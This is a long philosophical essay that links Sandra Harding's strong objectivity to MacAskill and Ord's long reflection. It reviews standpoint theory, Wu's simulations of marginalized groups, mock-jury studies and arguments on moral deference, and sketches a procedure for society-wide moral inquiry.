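# Strong objectivity as a procedure for society-wide moral inquiry

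## Strong objectivity and the idea of a long reflection

Strong objectivity is a standard for research that Sandra Harding developed in feminist philosophy of science. *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding 1993) argues that researchers get a less partial and distorted picture of a society when they take their questions from the lives of people at its margins and study themselves as critically as they study their subject. In the long reflection, proposed by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, humanity would first make the world safe from catastrophe and then work out what it values before anyone takes an irreversible step, such as settling other star systems.

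Harding wrote about biology and sociology, while MacAskill and Ord wrote about the next thousand or million years. Both projects face the problem of how an inquiry can find a mistake that all its participants make.

### What ordinary method misses

Feminist researchers had found sexist assumptions in much accepted work in biology and the social sciences, and their own research, which had an open political aim, often gave the better account. Harding began by asking how this could happen if values spoil research. Many of the researchers thought that the older work was careless and that stricter use of the existing methods would have caught the bias. Harding calls this view spontaneous feminist empiricism, and she thinks it covers only part of the problem.

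Her objection turns on what repetition can and cannot do. Suppose several teams run the same experiment. The phenomenon stays the same while the observers vary, so if one team's values have colored its result, the result will stand out against what the other teams report. Now suppose that every team holds the value in question. All the reports lean the same way, they agree with each other, and the agreement looks like confirmation. Further repetition is no help, because there is no contrast left to notice. Nor, Harding adds, do the rules of method tell scientists to go and find observers whose social beliefs differ from their own. (Even the first half of this story flatters science, as she admits in a note: fraud, carelessness and unconscious bias get through as well.)

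Harding considers a research community that has shut out African Americans and women of all races, in a society that ranks people by race and sex and has no strong critique of that ranking. Everyone qualified to check a result benefits from this arrangement, whether or not they intend to. Harding finds it implausible that they would spot racist or sexist assumptions in one another's work.

The rules also do not cover one stage of research. Philosophers of science traditionally separate the context of discovery, in which researchers pick a problem, define their concepts and form hypotheses, from the context of justification, in which they test the hypotheses. Method in the usual sense governs only the testing, so researchers can bring in a shared assumption when they choose a problem and never test it. For example, a team that sets out to measure how much more altruistic women are by nature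 may do everything right from then on and never ask who gave women the caring work.

Harding calls the ideal that leaves these gaps open "weak objectivity". It requires research to be value-neutral, but in practice it removes the biases on which researchers differ and keeps the ones they all share. Other critics have called objectivity too rigorous, but Harding argues that this version is too lax to achieve neutrality. She also thinks neutrality is the wrong goal, because some values do less harm to research than others. She says that values that advance democracy have systematically produced less distorted beliefs. That is a broad historical generalization to make in a single sentence, but the argument about repetition does not depend on it.

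### Questions from marginalized lives

Strong objectivity extends method back to the choice of problems. Harding's main illustration comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Societies assign women most of the care of bodies (those of men, children, the old and the sick) and of the places where those bodies live. This frees men in the ruling groups to spend their days on abstractions. The better the women do the work, the less it looks like work to the men, until it seems natural. Someone who starts from the men's day has little reason to wonder about this arrangement, but starting from the women's day soon leads to questions about why the work falls to them and how the division affects the economy, the state and the family, and so men's lives too.

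Harding qualifies this advice heavily, and a working procedure depends on those qualifications. Marginalized lives give an inquiry its problems and its research agenda, "not the solutions". For example, care work may fall to women because of policymakers' beliefs and habits, and researchers then have to study those. A report of someone's experience helps frame a question but does not answer it. On Harding's account, the right starting point is necessary but not sufficient for maximizing objectivity.

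Anyone can begin their thinking from the lives of marginalized people. Hegel was not a slave, and Marx and Engels did not do the factory labor from which they theorized. Harding credits John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass with original feminist knowledge. But she requires members of dominant groups to listen to the people concerned, learn their history, take risks for their causes and look for their own part in the harm. She also wants women to actively direct the agendas of movements that claim to think from women's lives. A panel of professors who base their questions on what they imagine poverty is like does not meet these requirements.

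No single kind of life is the best starting point for inquiry. Feminist thought has drawn on the lives of rich and poor women, European and African women, lesbians and heterosexuals, and Harding says these lives are in important respects opposed to each other. An inquiry has to start from several of them and accept the conflict. She denies that this makes her a relativist. In her view, the claim that biology makes women unfit for government is false, not merely false for feminists. She rejects the idea that all social positions are equally good places to start, but doing so requires some prior way to tell who is marginalized.

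The rest of strong objectivity is strong reflexivity, the requirement that the inquirers and their society become objects of the inquiry, open to the same kinds of causal explanation as everything else in it. Harding argues that this is needed because beliefs held across a whole culture act as evidence at every stage, from choosing a problem to deciding when to stop collecting data and how to word the report. If social forces help explain why other people believe what they do, they also help explain what researchers believe, including their true beliefs. She adds that a study can be maximally critical of a community only if it starts from the lives that community has pushed aside. Self-examination among well-meaning experts therefore falls short of the standard, because they would be checking their shared assumptions against those same assumptions.

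Harding rejects the idea of keeping the old ideal of neutrality and just widening the method to cover the choice of problems. She grants that it is attractive, but objects mainly that it suggests good results could be free of their time and place. Even the results of feminist research will belong to the thought of their era, she says, and later generations will point to assumptions in them that nobody now notices.

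### Three theses

Harding's method belongs to standpoint theory, a family of views whose claims are easily confused. A person's social location is their position in social structures such as class, race, sex or disability, and it affects what they tend to notice. The situated knowledge thesis holds that social location shapes and limits what people know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* illustrates this with an example from Terri Elliott. One person approaches a building and sees the entrance, while another arrives in a wheelchair and sees a flight of stairs with no ramp. The thesis is hard to dispute in this form.

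The stronger epistemic advantage thesis holds that some disadvantaged positions make it easier to know certain things, above all how oppression works. Some critics have read this as a claim that oppressed people are automatically right, a reading the achievement thesis is meant to rule out. People have a perspective just by being in a social location, but they have to reach a standpoint, which is a critical understanding of that location, through political or intellectual struggle. The wheelchair user sees the stairs at once. Through organizing and arguing, people can come to understand that architects and legislators chose the stairs and could have chosen otherwise. The encyclopedia treats this understanding as a collective achievement of the people in the location, though it allows that others can take part in reaching it.

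The idea comes from Hegel, who thought that the relation between master and slave can be understood better from the slave's side. Marx, Engels and Georg Lukács developed it into the "standpoint of the proletariat", and feminist theorists took it up in the 1970s.

Someone could accept that knowledge is situated but deny that any position has an advantage. That view would support using a broad sample of starting points, with no special place for the margins. To justify starting from marginalized lives in particular, Harding needs some version of the epistemic advantage thesis, which is much more open to challenge than the example of the stairs.

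### The long reflection

MacAskill introduced the long reflection in interviews in 2018. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects these with related passages from other writers. MacAskill notes that Aristotle, though brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery on the ground that some people could not have good lives without it. People today probably hold views that their descendants will find just as appalling. If humanity spreads across the galaxy while holding such views, it may spread those errors permanently. MacAskill therefore proposes that people reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, avoid large irreversible choices, and work on finding out what is of value. He also sees a practical advantage, since people who disagree about the best future might all agree to investigate the question first and could coordinate on that.

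In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord made the long reflection the second of three phases in a grand strategy for humanity. In the first, humanity reaches existential security, where the risk of losing its whole future is low and stays low. In the third, after the long reflection, it works to fulfill its potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord pictures the reflection as a public conversation that people may join if they wish, while many get on with other projects. His sample questions include how to govern a growing number of planets, whether all humans should go on sharing certain qualities, and whether to aim for one unified future or many different ones. Humanity could act before the conversation is finished. In a passage that MichaelA quotes, Ord asks only that people be confident enough of the broad shape of what they want before each bold and potentially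 irreversible step.

Estimates of how long the long reflection would take range from centuries to perhaps a million years. MacAskill spoke in one interview of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another of perhaps a million years. He defended such figures as small compared with the future at stake, since humanity may last for billions of years. Ten thousand years is one hundred-thousandth of a billion years, the same share as about seven hours of an eighty-year life. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that the reflection would take centuries or more, with the Renaissance as a rough model. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he said that it could be "as long as it needs to be".

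The most recent writing makes the long reflection shorter and less central. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, introduces the broader idea of a viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, and treats the long reflection as one proposal for what a viatopia could be. A footnote in the newsletter edition, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, explains that with enough machine intelligence the reflection might not take very long in calendar time. *For A Deep Reflection*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, goes further and suggests that AI might eventually drive more progress in a few years than humans could make in a thousand. The reflection's purpose has changed less than its expected length. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill still warned against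 fixing today's best guesses in place forever.

The texts give little detail on how to run a long reflection, and their authors admit it. MacAskill said in 2018 that he would love to see more work on its structure. He wanted people to commit, during the reflection, only to what looks good on almost any moral view, such as higher intelligence, better knowledge of the world, more empathy, more time and more cooperation. He also considered dividing the universe among everyone alive and letting them trade, but worried that many people would then miss the correct moral view, if there is one. An endnote to *The Precipice* has perhaps the most concrete suggestion, which is that people could delay their own ability to choose options that would close off many others, or require a large supermajority to choose them. This covers when to act but leaves open how to inquire. The 2026 essay includes, among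 the conditions of a viatopia, a way of structuring collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time, but it doesn't describe how to do this.

Ord was asked by 80,000 Hours whether the whole affair might end up looking like ordinary politics.

He answered that the reflection would need a conversation that tracks the truth and reaches a consensus people would still accept in a thousand years, regardless of the balance of power today, and that present political discourse falls far short of this. He took some comfort that the conversation has already begun quietly among moral philosophers, authors and public intellectuals.

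Harding's diagnosis applies to that last remark with some force. Philosophers, authors and public intellectuals have much in common, including education and income, and more debate among them will expose the values on which they differ but not what they all take for granted. MacAskill's own example of Aristotle supports this. Aristotle had intelligence and moral commitment, two of the things one would most want more of in a reflection, but his reasoning about slavery began with the good things it made possible for other people rather than with the daily life of a slave.

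One case proves little, and shared errors might come to light without any special method. Over 10,000 years, social movements would presumably arise and expose them, as they have before. Harding agrees that movements do this, but she argues that researchers should not simply wait for them. Waiting could work over 10,000 years but not if AI compresses the reflection into a few, so the case for her method is stronger the shorter the reflection is.

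Strong objectivity still fits the long reflection imperfectly. MacAskill does not want the reflection to commit to any one moral methodology, and Harding's advice looks like one. The conflict is mild if the advice concerns only where questions come from, because a utilitarian and a Kantian can both try to answer a care worker's question. The conflict is sharper where Harding calls claims to universally valid ethical principles ethnocentric and says that only members of powerful groups could imagine that all rational creatures should accept them. Ord, by contrast, hopes for a lasting consensus, and MacAskill hopes that well-informed people would converge on the correct moral view if one exists. A procedure can adopt Harding's advice about where questions should come from without settling this dispute.

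### AI-assisted value inquiry

AI-assisted value inquiry uses AI systems to help people work out what matters and what they ought to do. Proposals differ mainly in how much of the judging they leave to humans. In the 2018 interviews, MacAskill wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people decided what is right. He would accept at most a gradual handover over a very long time, and thought it reckless to tell a capable system to figure out what is right and then do it. At the far end of the range, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that humans should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values in response to moral argument. The handover would come only after the systems had shown, among other things, that they are not scheming, reason well about philosophy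 and make good decisions when less is at stake.

### The procedure in outline

No published protocol appears to combine Harding's method with the long reflection. The steps below form one, based on the two literatures. They are for conveners, the people or bodies that set up and run an inquiry, whether a society-wide reflection or a smaller one that relies on AI.

1. Test whether the question suits the method. Harding designed it for questions about how a social order works, and not every moral question depends on that.
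2. Choose the starting points. The conveners draw up a starting list, the list of groups whose lives the inquiry will take its questions from, and give their reasons for each entry.
3. Draft the questions. People from the listed groups help to direct this work, and the questions may concern anyone, including those at the top.
4. Examine the inquirers. The conveners, their experts and the society whose assumptions they share come under the same scrutiny as the subject, from the same starting points.
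5. Judge the answers. Evidence and argument decide, and nobody's social location settles a question.
6. Revise the choice. Hierarchies change, and Harding herself expected her theory to have historical limits, so the conveners reopen the starting list at set intervals and before any decision that nobody could reverse.

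## Why disadvantaged positions might reveal more, and what the evidence shows

Anyone who runs an inquiry on Harding's model spends time and money working with people at the margins and gives up some other questions. That makes sense only if disadvantaged positions reveal more than others. Philosophers have proposed several mechanisms that could produce such an advantage, and one philosopher has built a computer model in which it appears. There are fewer experiments, and the best of them test the related idea that mixed groups think better than uniform ones.

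### Experience, incentives and networks

Suppose an employee wonders whether a manager's joke about her accent was a slight. A colleague with the same accent has probably heard many such jokes, some of them harmless, and can compare this one with those. He has a reason to work out whether it was a slight, since the next joke may be about him. He can also ask other people he knows in the same position. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a blog post on how to inquire into oppression, attributes this advantage to experience, incentives and networks. ("Zetetic" means concerned with inquiry.) The point about networks comes from the philosopher Lidal Dror, whose account later writers have built on or disputed.

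Incentives look like the weakest of the three. A person with a strong motive to call out slights may call out too many, so a motive to notice something is not yet a motive to be accurate. The argument also takes for granted that the group is oppressed, as Cormick (2022) points out in *Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness?*

Dror thinks oppressed people tend to have the advantage but nothing guarantees it. In a passage quoted in Vanello's *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (2025), Dror says oppression is wrong largely because of objective facts, namely that some people get unequal treatment or have less freedom than others. Outsiders can in principle discover these facts, so Dror concludes that they are to blame when they don't. Vanello agrees about the blame but argues that being wronged also gives people a distinctive understanding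 of the wrong, one that is more moral than factual. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppressed people also have an advantage from their emotions. Both papers extend the thesis through argument rather than experiment.

If experience, incentives and networks explain why disadvantaged positions might reveal more, then social location is only a proxy for them. Suppose six in ten members of a minority have experienced housing discrimination, compared with one in ten people outside it. An interviewer looking for people with that experience should interview members of the minority if group membership is all she knows. If she can ask people about the experience itself, she should choose by their answers, which would exclude four in ten members and include some outsiders. Cardiff University's post makes the same argument in terms of expected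 accuracy. Social location is the best guide available when an inquirer knows nothing else about two people, but more detailed information about their experiences, incentives and contacts should largely replace it.

This would pass over, for example, someone who grew up too rich for discrimination to reach them, and someone who has just arrived from a country where their race was no disadvantage. In the comments under the post, Zsuzsanna Chappell asked whether inquirers could learn something by comparing people who suffered a disadvantage with people who escaped it. The reply was that it depends on how they escaped. Others can learn little from someone who was protected by money, but they can learn from someone who found ways to avoid or resist the treatment.

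For conveners, this means that a starting list of groups is only a rough guide to where to look. Once there, they should ask what particular people have been through. The argument has a gap, though, because the post is about gathering evidence on a question somebody has already chosen, while Harding's advice is mainly about choosing the question. The mechanisms plausibly apply to that choice too, since people rarely ask about an arrangement that has never given them trouble, and comparing experiences can show that a private grievance is part of a wider pattern. But this extends the argument and needs its own evidence.

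Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, divides the advantage differently, into having more evidence and handling evidence better, for instance through habits of attention that a vulnerable person has to develop. Toole opens with the example of a non-disabled expert hired to make a city block accessible. A wheelchair user may know facts about curbs that the expert doesn't, and may also be quicker to spot a bad curb on a plan. Toole compares the work of reaching a standpoint to professional training, so the expert can learn to see the block properly, but only from people who already do.

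### What oppression takes away

The circumstances that teach people about oppression can also stop them from learning. *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong 2024) gives two examples. Poverty can keep children out of school, where they would have learned writing and arithmetic. A student from a poor family may be unable to afford a leading engineering university, and so lose access to its equipment, its research money and the people there. Almost by definition, people at the bottom of a society have less money, training, prestige and professional contact, all of which help with inquiry.

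Oppression can distort beliefs as well. Dror (2021), in *Oppression, False Consciousness, and Emancipation*, argues that oppressive systems last partly because their ideology gives the oppressed a distorted view of their own situation, traditionally called "false consciousness", even where they have advantages over everyone else in understanding it. For example, a woman may have all the relevant experience and still wrongly conclude that housework is simply what women are good at. Dror concludes that understanding oppression requires theory that goes beyond the current views of the oppressed. Harding could accept this, since on her account marginalized lives supply problems, not solutions, but it counts against an inquiry that only polls the groups on its starting list.

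Jeong accounts for the loss of resources by defining the epistemic advantage thesis more carefully. Social subordination harms a person's capacity for inquiry through its effects on money and schooling, but it may also improve that capacity through what the person sees and comes to understand. The thesis is that a marginalized background improves a person's capacity to inquire when resources are held fixed, so it concerns only the second effect. It could therefore be true even if the two effects together leave most marginalized people worse placed to answer a question than a professor with a research grant.

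Conveners cannot give anyone the experience of poverty, but they can pay people for their time, teach them statistics and lend them research staff. If they invite marginalized people and provide none of this, marginalization will still make it harder for those people to contribute, and the inquiry will probably gain less from their experience than the conveners hoped.

### Wu's model of an ignored group

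In *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin* (2022), the philosopher Jingyi Wu offers an explanation of the advantage that does not depend on what oppressed people go through. She starts from the claim, much less controversial than the advantage itself, that dominant groups often ignore what marginalized people tell them, while marginalized people have to listen to the dominant group. She then uses simulations to see how this affects each group's beliefs.

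Her motivating example is a consultant who wants to know why a company hired a candidate from a certain social group. One familiar explanation, that the best candidate won, works in about half of similar cases. A newer explanation, that the process was biased against everyone else, works either a little more often or a little less often. Nobody knows which, and the consultant can find out only by testing it. Economists call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the gambler who has to work out which arm of a slot machine pays better.

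Wu (2023) gives the details in *Those Who Know Better*, the dissertation that reprints the article. Option A succeeds half the time, and all the agents know this. In one set of runs, option B succeeds with probability 0.6, but the agents know only that the probability is either 0.6 or 0.4. The simulation then runs as follows.

1. Each agent starts with a random credence (degree of belief) between 0 and 1 that B is the better option.
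2. In every round, agents whose credence is above 0.5 try B once. The rest try A.
3. All agents share their results. Marginalized agents take account of everyone's results, and dominant agents take account only of those from their own group.
4. The agents update their credences by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

A third of the agents in these runs are marginalized, and Wu ran the simulation 10,000 times for each combination of settings. In other runs, she varied the community size from 3 to 18, the marginalized share from a sixth to two thirds, the trials per round from 1 to 20, and B's success rate from 0.51 to 0.8.

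Wu works through one update. An agent has a credence of 0.7 that B is better, tries B once and succeeds. A success has probability 0.6 if B is better and 0.4 if it is worse, so the new credence is

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.42 / 0.54 ≈ 0.78.

A failure would have lowered it to 0.28 / 0.46, or about 0.61. Each success with B multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Trials of A don't change these odds, because A succeeds half the time whether or not B is better.

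This makes early bad luck dangerous. An agent at 0.7 will abandon B once failures outnumber successes by three, but needs ten more successes than failures to get above 0.99. Once everybody has abandoned B, nobody gathers new evidence about it, so the mistake is permanent.

A small example shows how marginalized agents can benefit when dominant agents ignore their results. Suppose six agents, two of them marginalized, all start with 0.7 confidence that B is better than A. Each tries B once, and only one, a dominant agent, succeeds. (With a true success rate of 0.6, this few successes would be unusual, since exactly one in six happens about 4 percent of the time.) If everyone counted all the results, all six would fall to 0.32, switch to A and never find out that they were wrong. But the dominant agents count only their own one success and three failures, so they fall to 0.51 and keep trying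 B. The marginalized agents count all six trials, fall to 0.32 and switch to A, but they still receive the dominant agents' results. If three of the next four trials succeed, the dominant agents return to 0.7, and the marginalized agents rise to 0.51 and try B again.

Wu's runs can end in three ways. The whole community may settle on the truth, with every credence above 0.99, or the whole community may give up on B. The community may also split, with the marginalized group knowing the truth and the dominant group having given up on B. The reverse split cannot last, because marginalized agents would keep learning from the dominant group's successes.

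In the base model, the marginalized group reached the truth more often than the dominant group, reached it faster, and chose the better option more often along the way. The set-up nearly guarantees the first result, because the groups can remain split only when the marginalized group is right and the dominant group is wrong. The marginalized group's speed is not very surprising either, since its members have more data.

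Marginalized agents were right more often than agents in a community where everyone listens to everyone, even though both take in the same amount of data. They benefit because the dominant group learns more slowly, which keeps B under test for longer. This advantage grew with the marginalized group's share of the population, because the dominant group was then smaller and even slower. It was reliable only where learning took more than about three rounds on average, so it does not extend to easy problems. But the dominant group, and the unequal community as a whole, found the truth less often and more slowly than the community where everyone listens to everyone.

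Wu also tested how much the marginalized group's advantage depends on having more data. In communities of 18 where agents mostly connect with their own group, she set the odds of connection so that both groups had the same expected number of sources. With a third of the agents marginalized, a 0.8 chance of a link within a group and a 0.4 chance across groups, each agent can expect just under ten sources, counting itself. The marginalized group was still right more often, though generally slower. Wu also tried having the dominant agents discount the marginalized group's results instead of ignoring them. If they discount by half, a success that should raise a credence from 0.7 to 0.78 raises it only to 0.74. With discounting, both groups always ended up with the same belief, and the marginalized group's only advantage was reaching it sooner.

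The model shows only that the advantage is possible. Wu describes one-sided ignoring as sufficient for the advantage under the model's assumptions, but not necessary. The advantage also has little to do with oppression as such. Wu notes that the same mathematics describes industrial scientists who read academic papers but keep their own data secret, and they gain the same advantage. A dominant group that hides its own evidence and uses everyone else's would gain it too. All the agents start with the same question and cannot choose another, so the model cannot show that marginalized people would ask better questions, which is what Harding's method needs most.

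Kevin Zollman, who brought this type of model into the philosophy of science, added a caution in his reply to Wu's contribution to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. The marginalized group does well because it can use the dominant group's experiments for free. Where a society keeps a group out of education, the group may never see those results, and the model does not apply. Zollman stresses that this does not refute the advantage thesis for such groups. It removes one reason for believing it. Conveners who want to rely on Wu's mechanism would have to check two facts about a particular group: that others ignore what it knows, and that it has access to what they know. A domestic worker in a professor's house may satisfy both conditions. A subsistence farmer with no schooling and no internet connection probably fails the second. (What happens to the advantage once people start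 to listen is a separate problem for a procedure that tells them to.)

### Diversity or disadvantage

Studies of group decisions may not support standpoint theory, though they are often cited as if they did, and Jeong gives the clearest account of why. The two claims that could justify bringing marginalized people into research are the epistemic advantage thesis and the diversity thesis. The diversity thesis is that groups of people who think differently do better than groups who think alike.

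Jeong describes several ways in which diversity could help even if no one is a better inquirer than anyone else. One, the counterpart of Harding's point about repetition, is that biases which point in different directions are less likely to produce a false consensus. Another is that the members of a mixed group have more tools and information between them. For example, the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch could identify and explain things that mainstream economics in Europe and America had not, in part because he had access to data on Argentina and an interest in collecting them. Finally, people may be complacent when they talk in a uniform group and more alert in a mixed one.

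The advantage thesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that, once resources are equal, a marginalized background makes a person better able to inquire across a whole field. The usual argument for it appeals to "double vision". A servant has to learn how her employers see the world while keeping her own view, so she can compare the two. Jeong doubts that people can always combine the two views, and cites Uma Narayan's remark that colonial subjects made to learn the colonizer's language rarely master both languages.

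On the weak version, a marginalized background lets people see or do some useful things that others can't. A low-caste Indian woman who works in development studies may understand much better than her colleagues why women like her don't get relief after a flood. Jeong accepts this but denies that it amounts to an advantage in development studies, any more than a degree in statistics does. The weak version is only a claim about what marginalized people would add to a mixed group, so it becomes part of the diversity thesis.

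Harding's method draws on both claims. Her advice to start from the margins sounds like the advantage thesis, while her advice to start from several conflicting kinds of lives is an argument from diversity. Jeong argues that the advantage thesis gives no reason to value variety among the oppressed, and if anything suggests ranking them by how oppressed they are.

The difference between the diversity thesis and the strong advantage thesis may not matter much for most inquiries. If the conveners are professors and officials, marginalized lives are the ones left out, and diversity alone is a reason to start there. But if marginalized people already run the inquiry, the diversity thesis implies that they should bring in somebody else, perhaps a landlord or a banker, while the strong advantage thesis implies that they should bring in more marginalized people. The proxy argument also threatens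 only the strong advantage thesis. Jeong observes that if this thesis becomes a reason for hiring someone, opponents can answer that the employer should measure competence directly.

### Mock juries

The philosopher Cassandra Pinnick objected that standpoint theory lacks evidence for its claims. Toole counts Pinnick among critics who respond to a different problem, which is how marginalized people can have privileged access to evidence if evidence has to be open to everyone. Toole answers that outsiders can reach a standpoint through training. This addresses the problem of access but leaves open whether anyone has measured the claimed advantage.

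The psychologist Samuel Sommers ran one of the best-known experiments on the make-up of groups (*On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, 2006). He recruited most of his participants from real jury pools in Michigan, showed them the trial of a Black defendant and had them deliberate in groups of six. Of the 29 juries (*Racially Mixed Juries Deliberate More*, Diverse: Issues In Higher Education), 14 were all White and 15 had four White and two Black members. Sommers chose two because a single dissenter tends to keep quiet or give in.

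The mixed juries exchanged a wider range of information, and Black jurors did not account for all of the difference. White jurors in mixed groups cited more facts of the case, made fewer errors and were more willing to discuss racism than White jurors in all-White groups. They were also more lenient toward the defendant before discussion began, so what they learned in discussion cannot explain the whole effect.

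This is good evidence for the diversity thesis, though 29 groups is a small number. It is weak evidence for the advantage thesis, because experience, incentives and networks are all supposed to work through what marginalized people know, but the White jurors did better because of who else was on the jury. All-Black juries would help separate the two theses. In *Rating the Performance of Diverse Juries*, an interview with the law firm Carlton Fields, Sommers said that ideally he would have had some. His agreement with the court did not let him change the make-up of the remaining jury pool, so he already had as many Black participants as he could get.

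Joachim Krueger, a psychologist at Brown University, doubted that the result showed much even about diversity. In *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision making, study finds* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2006), he said that Sommers made too much of the differences in discussion, since the final outcomes did not differ. Sommers conceded that it is hard to call one decision better than another, but maintained that the mixed juries were more thorough and more accurate.

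A later pair of studies addressed this by giving juries a task they could get right or wrong. Amanda Bergold describes them in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In the first, which she ran with Margaret Kovera, 433 Black and White community members watched a mock trial and deliberated in juries of four to seven. Some saw a strong case against the defendant and others a weak one. Mixed juries were no better than uniform ones at telling a strong case from a weak one, and all kinds of juries gave verdicts in line with the strength of the evidence. The mixed juries did reason at a higher level, for instance by noticing a discrepancy in what the defense had said where others just repeated a fact. Since the uniform juries' verdicts already followed the evidence, the study may have left little room for improvement.

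The second study came closer to testing disadvantage. Bergold and Kovera had 329 undergraduates play a game with Monopoly money that left some of them feeling richer and more powerful than others, then put them into juries. Groups that mixed richer and poorer players deliberated more thoroughly than groups whose members were alike. Again, the benefit Bergold reports was associated with the mixture, not with being poor. The study is also hardly a fair test of Dror's mechanisms, because they require years of experience, or contacts, that players can't gain from an afternoon of having less Monopoly money.

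Pinnick's charge therefore still counts against the strong advantage thesis, although the diversity thesis has some experimental support. A proper test would give all-dominant, mixed and all-marginalized groups equal resources and compare their answers to questions about oppression that have known answers. The mixed groups should do best if the diversity thesis is right, and the all-marginalized groups should at least match them if the strong advantage thesis is right.

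Krueger's complaint is also relevant to a long reflection, where nobody can check the results against known correct answers. In Bergold and Kovera's first study, more sophisticated discussion did not lead to better verdicts. Conveners of a long reflection will be able to see whether a discussion was thorough, and will be tempted to conclude from this that its results are sound.

### Who perceives racism

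Other research tests whether individuals from different groups see the same amount of injustice in the same events. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* reports that White participants saw less harm than Black participants in an ambiguous case of cultural appropriation involving literature. In an overt case, a themed "culture party", both groups saw similar levels of harm. We would expect this pattern if experience trains people to notice harm that is hard to see, but also if Black participants read too much into unclear cases or White participants had a motive to excuse them. The study measured perception, not accuracy, so it supports the situated knowledge thesis but cannot settle who was right.

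The Marley hypothesis suggests a way around this. Named after Bob Marley, who sang about knowing your history, it holds that people deny racism partly because they are ignorant of past racism. Anyone can check historical knowledge against the documented record. If the group that perceives more racism also knows more of that record, then part of the difference in perception seems to come from knowledge and not just sensitivity.

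An experiment in *On the Intentionality of Cultural Products* tested the related prediction that exposure to history would change perception. Roughly 120 people saw a display of Black history of the kind found in majority-Black settings, a display of the kind found in majority-White settings, or neither. Average ratings of racism in American society were 4.13 after the majority-Black display, 3.84 after the majority-White display and 3.38 in the control group. Ratings after the majority-Black display were a little under half a standard deviation higher than in the other two conditions combined, a moderate effect. The article also describes the difference between the majority-White display and the control group as significant, but its p-value was 0.060, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

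The experiment supports the claim that exposure to a particular version of history can raise people's perception of racism. It does not show that the higher ratings were more accurate, because a one-sided display could also raise them. The result fits Dror's view better than the idea that outsiders cannot gain the insight. If a display can change people's perception of racism this much, the groups may differ at least partly in information, which others can acquire. An easy step for conveners would then be to have everyone at the table, themselves included, study the documented history of the groups on the starting list before anyone drafts a question.

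## Which moral questions the method can help with

The studies of juries and perceived racism deal with matters of fact, such as what a witness said or how common discrimination is. Moral inquiry also asks what people ought to do, and Harding says little about that. In the sciences she wrote about, measurements can contradict a bad hypothesis. Researchers who expect women to be more altruistic than men, for example, may find the opposite. No measurement would count so directly against the assumption that slavery is acceptable.

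Harding values the notion of objectivity partly because it separates how a group wants the world to be from how the world is. That separation is harder to keep in ethics, because some moral theories treat what people want, or would want on reflection, as evidence about what is right, and others hold that it is what makes something right.

Her argument about repetition applies better to moral inquiry. Philosophers often test a principle by asking whether its implications seem right to them and their colleagues. If they all share a bias, their agreement won't reveal it, just as repeating an experiment in laboratories that share a bias won't reveal that bias. Her remedy, starting from marginalized lives, is more doubtful. It might improve moral inquiry in several ways, some much better supported than others.

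### Four possible advantages

Consider a home carer whose agency pays her by the visit. Her position might give her:

- knowledge of facts that bear on a moral question, for instance that nobody pays her for the hour she spends on buses between clients
- knowledge of what a harm is like, such as having to leave a frightened man after fifteen minutes because the next client is waiting
- awareness that a question exists, here whether somebody owes her client a longer visit
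- correct moral verdicts, such as that the whole arrangement is unjust

Harding's argument mainly supports the claim about awareness. The carer's working day raises a question that the agency's accounts do not. The argument also gives some support to the claim about facts, through the experience, incentives and networks already described. It is less helpful on what a harm is like, because Harding treats reports of experience as help in framing a question. It gives no support to the claim about verdicts. If marginalized lives supply problems and not solutions, the carer's opinion of her contract must be tested against evidence and argument like anyone else's.

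Some philosophers want to go further. They think that outsiders should often simply believe marginalized people about right and wrong.

### Pearlman and Williams on deference

A restaurant owner has put up an all-gender bathroom sign with a mermaid or an alien on it. A non-binary customer tells the owner, who is neither transgender nor non-binary, that the sign is harmful and should come down, but gives no reasons. Pearlman and Williams argue in *Why You Ought to Defer* that the owner has a duty to believe the customer, although other considerations can override it.

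1. A listener has good reason to defer when the speaker knows more about the matter, when nothing tells strongly against the claim, and when the listener ought to trust the speaker on that subject.
2. Members of a marginalized group know more than outsiders about their experiences as members.
3. So, unless there is some special ground for doubt, outsiders have good reason to believe what members say about those experiences, including their moral claims.
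4. Refusing to believe them is also disrespectful, and it adds to a long history of ignoring such people.
5. The reasons for belief and the reasons of respect together turn a permission to defer into a duty.

The second step is about information. Pearlman and Williams limit their case to speakers who have relevant non-moral knowledge that the listener lacks, such as the customer's facts and experience. They do not claim that the customer would judge better than the owner if both knew the same things. The fourth step is about respect for the customer, which is a reason to treat people well but not evidence that what they say is true. An owner can reasonably let both considerations count because a new sign costs very little, but conveners who want to know what is right for the next thousand years have to keep them separate.

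A listener with the kind of trust Pearlman and Williams describe also stops looking for other opinions, although new information may still change her mind and she may read more to understand. Such trust suits a decision about a sign much better than an inquiry.

Their distinction between two kinds of deference is more useful to conveners. Epistemic deference means believing what someone says because one trusts them. Actional deference means acting on what they say, whether or not one believes it. Suppose a friend who once lied about something similar says that a teacher molested her. Pearlman and Williams think that it may be wrong to believe her outright, but that one should still comfort her and warn her before a film with sexual violence. A long reflection could similarly suspend a practice that a group calls harmful while investigating the complaint, which fits well with the aim of avoiding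 irreversible steps.

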